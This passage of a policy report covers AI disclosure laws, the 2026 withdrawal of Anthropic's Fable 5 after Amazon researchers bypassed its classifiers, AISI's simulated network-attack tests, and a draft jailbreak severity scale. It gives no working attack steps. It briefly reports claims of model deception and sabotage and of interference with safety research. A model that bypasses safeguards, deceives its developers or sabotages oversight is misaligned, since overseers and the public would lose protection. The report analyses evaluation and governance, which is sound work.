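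Singer and colleagues count the level of detail in a company's framework among the choices that will shape the system for years. The Codex dispute illustrates why. A company can interpret a vague framework in its own favor when a model is ready for sale, but a very detailed one gives it a reason to promise less. Singer and colleagues also think California must make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and must decide how to sort the reports. For enforcement, they want a stronger system of evaluation and assessment, since government bodies can't verify much without people able to do the work.

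Their own summary calls SB 53 a critical first step. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles of AI governance, found only partial or vague alignment, and questioned whether a law based on disclosure can deal with catastrophic risk at all.

The "verify" half of "trust but verify" is certainly the weaker half of SB 53. The law does not provide for government tests of models or for inspectors, and the documents it requires go to the Office of Emergency Services as summaries. When Bonta wanted more from OpenAI, he had to issue subpoenas, and he is now in court complaining about the answers. The Carnegie group is well placed to see these problems, but some members have since joined the organisations concerned. One writer now works for the Office of Emergency Services, another works for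 Anthropic, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI.

New York and Illinois have followed California with similar laws, according to Singer and colleagues. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has happened, compared with 15 days in California. In December 2025 the governor announced that the maximum penalty would be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and that the state would create an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2027.

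Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits, a requirement California dropped. Annual audits are better suited to checking a company's practices than its products, because new versions sometimes come out only a month apart and an auditor can't vouch for each one. The auditor can check whether the company follows its framework from one release to the next. Before GPT-5.3-Codex went on sale, an auditor would have been a natural choice to consult about what OpenAI's framework meant. The value of the audits will depend on how much the auditors can see and how much of their findings the public can read.

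### What Europe's AI Office sees and the public does not

The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since 2 August 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce their risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

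The Act requires developers to disclose different information to different readers. Every developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data. It must also give technical documents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, on request, and explain the model's capabilities and limitations to companies that build it into their own products. Developers of some open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. A firm that uses a model in a triage tool for hospitals is entitled to the explanation, but the hospital that buys the tool has to rely on what the firm passes on, and patients are another step removed from the developer.

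Most of the detail on safety is in the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show another way that it complies with the Act. Meta declined to sign that summer, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

A signatory sends the AI Office its safety framework and then a model report for each model with systemic risk, normally by the time it puts the model on the European market. A company acting in good faith may send the model report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim report. The model report must explain why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable, what safety margin it left, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. It must also describe how the company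 decided to go ahead and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

For each relevant evaluation, the report includes at least five randomly chosen examples of test inputs and model outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. The report also includes any available reports from independent external evaluators. The Code generally requires signatories to use such evaluators, unless the model is sufficiently similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for suitable evaluators and found none. California requires developers to disclose only how far external evaluators were involved.

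The model report would fill several gaps that Reed and colleagues found in system cards. A European official can now see examples from the tests, read under what conditions the company's reasoning would fail, and ask the company about anything unclear.

The public gets less. Signatories publish summarised versions of the framework and the model report only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary of the model report should give a high-level description of the risk assessment's results and the measures the company took. The company has a good deal of room in interpreting "necessary" and no reason to read the word broadly.

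The Code's incident rules are stricter than California's. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face fits the cybersecurity category much better than it fits any of SB 53's definitions. It's less clear how far the reporting duty applies to a prototype the company never put on the market.

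The European system gives the AI Office a good basis for judgement and leaves everyone else to rely on that judgement. This reliance is easier to defend for a virology question than for a company's explanation of why it considers a risk acceptable.

### Voluntary promises for comparison

The White House accord of September 2026, by contrast, is voluntary, and an investor or campaigner who thinks a signatory has broken it can't ask a court to decide. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* described it as a statement of principles committing Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to "robust internal controls". The Associated Press reported that it also covers an outside auditor and a board committee. These are useful commitments, and Meta agreed to them after refusing Europe's Code.

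President Trump also issued an executive order in December 2025 discouraging states from regulating AI, and Wiener regards it as a threat to SB 53. Wiener thinks his law would make a good national standard, and he called it absurd for the federal government to do nothing itself and tell the states to do nothing either.

The G7 countries started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023. Its reporting framework is also voluntary, but it is meant to make information public. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has run the framework since February 2025. Companies answer a common questionnaire on how they identify risks, manage security, report to the public and govern themselves, and the OECD posts the answers online. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025) compared the first 20 organisations to take part.

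Because companies all answer the same questions, readers can compare their answers directly, which is hard to do with system cards. However, the answers describe a company's general practices and contain few results for particular models. The OECD doesn't check them, so a company that tests carelessly but writes well could still give impressive answers. There is also no confidential version for regulators.

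### New York City's test of mandatory audit summaries

These laws are too new to show whether compulsory disclosure works, but New York City has enforced a related disclosure law, Local Law 144, since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote must commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

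The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool passes 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratio but does not require any action if it is low.

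For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 13 notices to candidates and 18 audit summaries, which means under 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, since some may not have used such a tool. The law also covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and the city's rules define this narrowly, so an employer can decide that the law doesn't apply because its managers have the final say. From outside, an employer that breaks the law looks the same as one the law doesn't cover, so an investigator can't infer anything from a missing audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". An employer whose audit would show a ratio of 0.6 also has a reason to take the narrow view, because a rejected applicant's lawyer could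 use the result against it.

New York City did little to check whether employers complied with its law on automated hiring tools. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two in about two years. Few rejected candidates would know that a tool had scored them, let alone that they could complain. When auditors tested the city's helpline, three-quarters of their calls about these tools did not reach the right place.

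SB 53 avoids part of this problem. Computing power and revenue are easier to establish than whether a manager really made the decision, and only a few companies meet both conditions, so a missing framework would be obvious. But the same weakness affects incident reporting, because developers decide whether an event counts as a critical safety incident, just as GPT-5.3-Codex's developer decided that the model lacked long-range autonomy. If the Office of Emergency Services receives no incident report, it can't tell whether nothing happened or the company judged that an event didn't qualify.

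### How much agreement a law can compel

Of the four kinds of agreement, a disclosure duty is most likely to produce the first, agreement on what was measured. Europe's model report works well for this because the AI Office can ask for the test material and the evaluators' reports. SB 53 is weaker, since a summary of results can leave out most of what a reader needs to interpret them. In the hypothetical virology test, the developer could comply with SB 53 by reporting that its model stayed below the threshold, without disclosing the experts' 22% or even the model's 44%.

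A ban on misleading statements slightly limits what a company can say its test results show, since the company can't honestly claim that a test ruled out a danger the test didn't cover. But reasonable people can interpret the same result differently, and SB 53 protects reasonable interpretations made in good faith.

The law does least to help people agree on acceptable risk. California lets the developer set its own threshold, and Europe asks the developer to justify the risks it accepts, though the AI Office can dispute the justification. Neither gives patients' groups a say. SB 53 does let people settle whether a company kept its commitments, which doesn't require agreement on risk. In the Codex dispute, for example, the Midas Project had to prove only that OpenAI had promised safeguards and not supplied them, not that the model was dangerous. A patients' group that thinks a company's threshold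 is far too high can make the same argument if the company crosses it, but can't use that argument to get the threshold lowered.

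## How governments and companies acted on the same reports in 2026

SB 53 lets California fine a developer, but it doesn't let anyone take a model off the market. In June 2026 the US government instead used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Two months earlier, officials in the United States, Canada and Britain had responded to a closely related Anthropic model with warnings and meetings. Both times, Anthropic had published a system card and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the model, so the parties had much of the same material.

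### The model Anthropic held back

Anthropic published its system card for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The card was 244 pages long, according to Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026), and Anthropic had decided not to release the model generally because it was too good at finding unknown flaws in software. Instead, Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own systems before attackers found the same flaws. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the first group was 12 American technology and financial firms. About 40 more American software companies followed.

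Outsiders had some reason to be wary. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) counted 18 published comparisons in the card and found Mythos Preview ahead of the best rival in 17. But Anthropic had run the tests itself, and nobody had independently verified the figures. A company can also gain from calling its product too dangerous to sell. Herrera and Nolan recall that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had accused Anthropic in October 2025 of fear-mongering to win favourable regulation.

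AISI, which had no product to sell, describes two kinds of test in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In capture-the-flag tasks, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also ran the model on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where a full attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to complete takeover, and would take people about 20 hours by AISI's estimate. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

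Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI also listed several differences from a real attack. Its testers told the model to attack and gave it network access, there were no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business systems once it had network access, but AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

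These conditions made the attack easier than a real one, but the test may still have understated the danger because AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Results were still improving at the cap, so an attacker with more money might do better. The model also failed on a range that simulates industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack a power station.

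### What the banks were prepared for

Financial authorities responded quickly. The Bank of Canada met banks and other financial firms three days after the card came out, which left outsiders little time to check Anthropic's figures. On 13 April, Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had warned bank executives to take Mythos seriously and to use it to find weaknesses, and that Wall Street banks had begun testing it. According to Herrera and Nolan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American response largely because attacks using Mythos could threaten the global financial system.

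The Bank of England put the model on the agenda of its Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which brings financial firms and officials together to plan for disruption. Britain's Treasury, the Financial Conduct Authority and the National Cyber Security Centre were due to send representatives. The group met on 22 April and said the industry was "prepared" for such models and for the "opportunities for growth and efficiency that they bring", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026).

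AISI's results neither contradict nor support that statement. A large bank has security staff who watch its network, and AISI tested a network without any. A bank could therefore say that the 3 successes in 10 did not apply to it, though a critic could answer that nobody had yet shown how far the model would get against a bank. Finding out would require running the model on a copy of a bank's network, with the defences on and the staff at work, and counting how many of the 32 steps it completed before anybody noticed. AISI plans to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. The Wall Street banks may have learned something similar from their own tests, but they have good reason not to publish their weaknesses.

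Doubts about the alarm were mild at first. Ars Technica's writer introduced Anthropic's claim about the model's hacking skills with "Whatever the truth of this claim". Much firmer doubts came in June, when about 100 security professionals signed an open letter on Anthropic's newer models. They wrote that AI had been finding bugs and producing working exploits at a superhuman level since the previous year, and that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at it. AISI's figures partly support them, since Opus 4.6 was already completing half the steps of the simulated attack. But the attack succeeds only if every step is completed, and Mythos Preview was the first model to do that. AISI described the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly, which both sides could cite in their favor.

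In April, everyone could agree to look for flaws, install updates and keep proper logs without settling whether Mythos was a turning point or a modest improvement, because these steps are worth taking either way. The harder question of how much risk to accept from a general release did not come up, because Anthropic had already decided against one. The reported guest list for the Bank of England's meetings did not include bank customers, who would lose access to their money in a successful attack. Their absence attracted little notice, since the model was restricted and no proposal would have placed a heavy burden on anyone.

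This agreement depended on which organisations had access, and their number grew. Anthropic later gave the US government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad, and the administration approved it. The company then added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, say one of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. Other press accounts named SK Telecom, which said the suspicion had no basis. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The Post reported that the episode still damaged the security agencies' trust in Anthropic, and that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic's next model came out.

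### Four days in June

Anthropic released that model in two forms on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 went to vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect risky requests. Fable 5 routes certain requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

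In the system card, Anthropic judged the cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. Outside testers, including AISI, had attacked them before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. Anthropic warned that people would probably find narrower jailbreaks.

Readers drew opposite conclusions from these tests. Improve the News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards*, a digest that prints rival accounts side by side, presents both views. In one, this was the closest the industry had come to a responsible release, because more than 1,000 hours of outside attacks had produced no universal jailbreak. In the other, the safeguards only delayed the problem, because AISI had made progress towards a jailbreak within its initial testing period. Both findings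 could be true, since testers can make progress towards a jailbreak without achieving one.

Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to get past a safeguard in Fable 5 and told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They urged him to tell Bessent, and he did so that day. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

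Two unnamed people gave conflicting accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without giving details, and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it received an order at 5:21 p.m. to suspend access for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. American export rules treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

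The Commerce Department did not publish the order, but a US official confirmed to Bloomberg Law that the department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Bloomberg also obtained a copy. According to Herrera and Nolan, the order required government approval before any user abroad or any foreign national could have either model, and it threatened civil and criminal penalties. The claim that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern comes from Anthropic.

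### What each side relied on

Anthropic argued that the Amazon researchers had found little. It said the government had given it only spoken evidence, and that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, previously known flaws. Anthropic later described its own tests in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same.

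Before the order, Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, a security expert who runs Luta Security, to review Amazon's paper. She told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the paper's contents, because the researchers had got the model to do what people defending their systems need it to do. Kahn (2026), in *'Fix this code'*, reports that she also thought any attempt to stop the behaviour would only weaken the model for defence.

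Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, organised the open letter. According to SC Media, he and the other signatories asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the order. They argued that Amazon's researchers had enabled only a review of code for security problems, which other models could also do. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos added that nobody could give Fable 5 all of a large program such as Linux and ask for all its security bugs, and that Amazon did not claim otherwise.

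The signatories used rival models in their work, so they were better placed to say what those models could do than to judge the Amazon paper. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* quotes Moussouris as writing that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper. About 100 experts therefore endorsed an interpretation of a paper that perhaps only one of them, chosen by Anthropic, had seen.

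The government's reasoning is known only from officials' remarks, most of them anonymous. They maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. One told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. This partly answers the argument that weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic found no difference between what Fable 5 had produced and what other models produce, but officials seem to have been thinking about what else the safeguards were holding back, which that comparison did not address.

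Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and it replied that the Amazon technique had reached only into this margin. Testers could investigate whether the technique could go further, and Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. But officials had about a day between Jassy's call and the order, too little time to check that themselves.

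The same comparison with weaker models could also support a different conclusion. Jassy had told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all companies' frontier models. If GPT-5.5 can do what alarmed Amazon, that may be a reason to leave Fable 5 alone or to examine GPT-5.5 more closely.

Much of this evidence was never public:

| Evidence | Who could examine it | Whose account the public has |
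|---|---|---|
| Amazon's paper | Amazon, Anthropic, US officials and apparently one outside expert | Mainly Anthropic's and that expert's |
| The order of 12 June | Anthropic, and Bloomberg through a leaked copy | Anthropic's statement and press reports |
| Attacks on the safeguards before launch | The testers and Anthropic | Mainly Anthropic's, in the system card |
| Tests of weaker models on the same flaws | Anthropic | Anthropic's |
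| The government's test of the safeguards in June | Officials and Anthropic | Anthropic's |

The system card played a small part in the dispute. While Simula's reviewers were going through it, the negotiators were arguing over a paper that wasn't in it. On 25 June, with the models still offline, Anthropic corrected the card because its summary rated the alignment risk "low" while its detailed section rated it "very low". The card had contained both ratings for 16 days, but neither seems to have come up in the dispute.

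### How the order ended

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend. Sacks wrote publicly that the problem should be easy to resolve and that Anthropic had to act next. By Tuesday 16 June, according to Herrera and Nolan, the talks had ended without a result. On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned to customers the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

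Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the specific technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. It also says that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not seem to have published a report on these tests. Lutnick said publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. His comment confirms that some analysis took place but does not include the results.

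If Anthropic's account of the test is right, it is awkward for the government, whose own experts thought highly of the safeguards it had found inadequate two weeks earlier. The account also casts doubt on Anthropic's fix. When the new classifier blocks a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic lists among the models that could find the same flaws and produce the same exploit. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and might refuse. But if the comparison with weaker models was sound, the fix can't have done much to stop an attacker, who could use one of the other models on the list.

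Anthropic also promised to let designated government officials access and test models and their safeguards before broad release, when those models materially advance AI capabilities in areas relevant to national security. It promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, show them its threat intelligence reports before publication, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

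Anthropic did not concede the point about Fable 5. When the models returned, CIO Dive reported, the company still insisted that they had always been safe and that the government had exaggerated the situation. The parties had agreed on what to do but still disagreed about what the finding showed. The four parties in the invented virology case might have done the same with their scheme for vetted laboratories.

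| | Mythos Preview, April | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June |
|---|---|---|
| What was measured | Little open dispute over the figures | Agreement on what the model had produced, but not on whether to call it a bypass |
| What it shows | Left open: AISI would not extend its result to well-defended networks | No agreement, even after the order ended |
| What risk is acceptable | Not tested, because Anthropic had held the model back | No agreement: Anthropic accepted that some narrow jailbreaks would happen, while officials reportedly wanted safeguards nobody could bypass |
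| What to do | Agreement on finding and repairing flaws | Agreement after 18 days on a new classifier and early government access |

### Evidence or authority

Perhaps the administration's real concern in June was control over who could use the most capable models, not the evidence. On this view, Anthropic had been deciding that largely by itself, and Amazon's finding gave officials an occasion to step in.

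The scope of the order is the best evidence that officials wanted to choose who used the models. Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, but the order also covered Mythos 5. The vetted organisations using Mythos 5 already had a version with the relevant safeguards lifted, so Amazon's finding gave no reason to cut them off. When the government relented, it restored this more dangerous version first, for organisations it had approved. Officials who wanted to choose the users might well have done this, but it is less obvious why officials mainly worried about a weak safeguard would.

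The dispute also began before the finding. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose" because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The administration ordered federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which Anthropic is challenging in court. The argument over the Glasswing list followed. Politics may also have affected how the administration read the evidence. The expert review was meant to calm the dispute, but Kahn relays an Axios report, based on an unnamed source, that the administration saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's decision to consult her might have inflamed matters.

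An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. Another person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime".

Authority doesn't explain everything. The National Security Agency had wanted export controls before the launch, and a source close to Anthropic says the company told the government about the release several times and met no objection. Officials acted within about a day of hearing from Amazon, so the finding clearly influenced them. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access when it first heard of it. The government may also have had information it could not share, and the contents of the calls from the other five companies are not public. But Anthropic said in a statement reported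 by Fortune (2026) that the White House never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their talks, which makes that less likely to have been an undisclosed reason.

Amazon's evidence best explains the timing of the order, and the struggle over authority best explains its breadth and the terms on which it ended. Both explanations involve a dispute over who had to prove what, which further tests of Fable 5 could not have settled. Anthropic thought the government should show a serious danger before recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, while officials thought Anthropic should satisfy them before selling such a model at all.

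Anthropic wrote on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that Commerce had relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems, and that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". No court ruled on the order before it was lifted. Anthropic's new commitments to the government are voluntary, so the next dispute could begin in a similar way.

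Anthropic had predicted that someone would find a narrow jailbreak, and within days someone did. The system card and launch documents had prepared readers for this, but the company and the government had not agreed on how to respond. A better system card might have helped if it had addressed that question. If the two had agreed beforehand which kinds of jailbreak would justify a warning, a repair or a recall, they could have spent 12 June arguing about which kind Amazon had found, which is a question for technical staff.

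### Who gets to write the scale

To supply that missing agreement, Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Assessors score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. They add up the scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise at their discretion but not lower. Software security already has a common severity scale for flaws in programs, and officials and companies could use a similar one for AI.

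The draft leans towards Anthropic's side of the June argument. If a jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond what comparable public tools offer, it scores zero for capability gain, and scoring stops there with a result of CJS-0. Based on Anthropic's tests of weaker models, the Amazon finding would probably have been rated CJS-0. An official worried about what else the jailbreak could unlock would have wanted the scoring to include a question about that.

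The baseline also changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model discover it in December 2021 would have been serious, but one that does so today scores zero because every scanner detects the flaw. This is sensible for a single flaw. But when a competitor releases a model with stronger hacking skills, jailbreaks of everyone else's models become less severe on the scale, even though the public is in more danger. The scale does not account for Jassy's worry about all frontier models together.

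Hardly anyone outside the companies and the US government had a say in these decisions. The order cut off foreign customers and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but the company reached its settlement with American officials. Governments abroad had been pressing for access to Mythos since April. At the G7 summit on 17 June, Amodei urged leaders not to splinter over AI regulation, but the decision remained with Washington. Nobody asked the people who would suffer in a cyberattack how to weigh the benefits of access against the risks. Hospital patients, for example, are safer from ransomware if their hospital's security staff can use Fable 5 and in more danger if attackers can. After the models had returned, Anthropic published a post on the draft scale and invited civil society to comment by email.

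## What civil society and affected groups can do with the documents

When Anthropic asked civil society to comment on its draft jailbreak scale, it was addressing both campaign groups and people affected by AI systems. Groups such as the Midas Project, Encode and PauseAI have people who read system cards line by line and can write to a company within days of a release. Patients, job applicants and bank customers almost never open one. Many don't know that an AI system had a part in what happened to them, and the card would describe a general model instead of the product their hospital or employer uses.

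Expert groups often speak for affected people, but they choose which dangers to pursue. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was about deception and sabotage. Simula's reviewers were most struck by Mythos 5's interference with safety research, but they also found that the model handled conversations about self-harm less well. The parent of a suicidal teenager would care far more about the self-harm finding, but would have to know that the system card exists and find the passage.

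### What lawyers and advocates saw in the cards

The most detailed evidence on how outsiders judge these documents comes from Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova (2024), in *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?* Between July and October 2023 they interviewed 19 people, 13 who worked in civil society and six lawyers working on regulation, for about an hour each. All had helped inform AI policy and had looked into the harm that companies' systems do.

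The researchers first asked each participant to imagine a magic sheet of paper that could answer any question about an AI system, and to decide what to ask it. Participants therefore said what they needed before they saw what companies offer. They then chose from five kinds of document (Google's Model Cards and Data Cards, Microsoft's Datasheets for Datasets and Transparency Notes, and Meta's System Cards) and thought aloud while reading a completed example. Finally, they discussed invented scenarios in which companies did things differently.

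Participants thought the documents were worth having, but they named four barriers to using them to protect people.

Participants thought the documents put affected people second. Model cards concentrate on accuracy, while the community groups one researcher had talked to feared surveillance itself. "A more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better," the researcher said. Another participant liked the sample ranking rule in Meta's card for the Instagram feed, but suspected that Meta had picked a harmless one and wanted the full list of rules to work out which groups each might hurt.

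Participants also expected companies to show off their safest models. A company's lawyers worry that admitting a danger creates liability, so the models that most need outside criticism are the least likely to get a public document. One lawyer feared that the documents that did get published would use up campaigners' time. Participants wanted to see documents for unfinished models, while there was still time to change them. They also wanted to know who had framed the problem, what staff had to achieve to get promoted, and how much the people labelling the data earned. A reporting standard like STREAM doesn't cover any of this.

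Several people thought that everybody relied too much on transparency. One researcher called it the least controversial demand and also the least likely to make a company do anything. A lawyer who read Microsoft's note on a tool that detects sentiment in text thought the limitations it listed were too serious for the product to be on sale, even with a note.

Finally, they objected that the documents shift responsibility onto other people. Microsoft's notes mention "the choices system owners can make", where the system owners are the customers who install the system, but a community advocate wanted to read about the choices Microsoft had made.

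Kawakami and colleagues attribute these barriers to conflicting aims. Participants wanted documents that protect people, but believed companies wanted documents that make self-regulation look sufficient. The interviews are evidence only of what participants believed about companies' motives. The researchers also talked to four industry practitioners, but only to prepare the interviews.

The sample has clear limits. Sixteen of the 19 participants worked in the United States. The researchers did the work at Microsoft, which had produced two of the five documents, and some people refused on moral grounds to join research funded by a technology company. Kawakami and colleagues think their participants were therefore friendlier to the industry than civil society as a whole, which would mean the study understates civil society's criticism. Nobody took part as a patient, tenant or job applicant,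 so the evidence about what affected people need is second-hand.

The documents were also older and mostly shorter than today's cards, and many covered narrow tools such as face detection. The complaint that developers document only safe models is weaker now, because they publish long cards for the models they consider most dangerous, including one that Anthropic declined to release generally. It still applies to internal-only models. The complaint that the documents neglect affected people seems stronger than it was in 2023, since a frontier card now runs to hundreds of pages, mostly about catastrophic misuse and loss of control. No later study seems to have tested a 2026 system card with the same kinds of reader.

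### Protesting about a late card

Civil society groups can notice that a system card is missing even if they lack the expertise to interpret one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a card. At a summit in Seoul the year before, Google and other developers had promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to explain whether outsiders such as government institutes took part in the testing. Google published a short card with little on safety 22 days after the release, then a 17-page version describing specific tests on 28 April.

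In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK. They included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns for children's rights online. The signatories accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises and asked it to set a timetable for future safety reports. Google told Time magazine that it was keeping its public commitments and that its models go through rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute. It also said it had given the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the release.

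Part of the dispute was about what counts as a release. In April a Google manager had explained the missing card by saying that the launch was "experimental" and that a card would come with the full release. By then anyone with a free account could use the model. The parliamentarians replied that the label did not cancel the company's obligation. They were right, because the public's need for safety information depends on who can use a model, not on what the company calls the launch.

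The longer card had been out for four months by the time of the letter, so the letter did not prompt it. Complaints from journalists and researchers in the spring may have sped up its release, though Google had already said one would come. The protest did reveal when the institute got the model, which the card had omitted.

Almost anyone can make this kind of protest, since it requires only a date and a broken promise, but it gives people little influence over what the company then publishes. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied campaigners' request for a card, but it still lacked the expert scores that Reed and colleagues had to look up for themselves.

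### Reading for mistakes

Finding a fault inside a card takes much longer, and many of the people who do it write on blogs and forums, some under pseudonyms. After working through Anthropic's 120-page card for Claude 4, nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, could defend its conclusions only by supposing that Anthropic had unstated reasons for them. The card also describes serious problems that outside testers found in an early snapshot of the model, most of which Anthropic attributed to a fault not yet fixed in that snapshot. In *Notes on Claude 4 System Card*, a reader with experience of conventional audits recalled that when an audit finds many problems, nobody has had time to look for the ones that are hard to find. Fixing the fault is therefore not much reassurance about other problems, although the reader was unsure how well the lesson carries over from ordinary software.

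These readers are few, and they get tired. At the end of November 2026, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that he had returned from holiday to a backlog. He had covered OpenAI's card for its Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 models, but he still had to write a post on what the models could do, and he had not given Google's Gemini Neon the attention it probably deserved.

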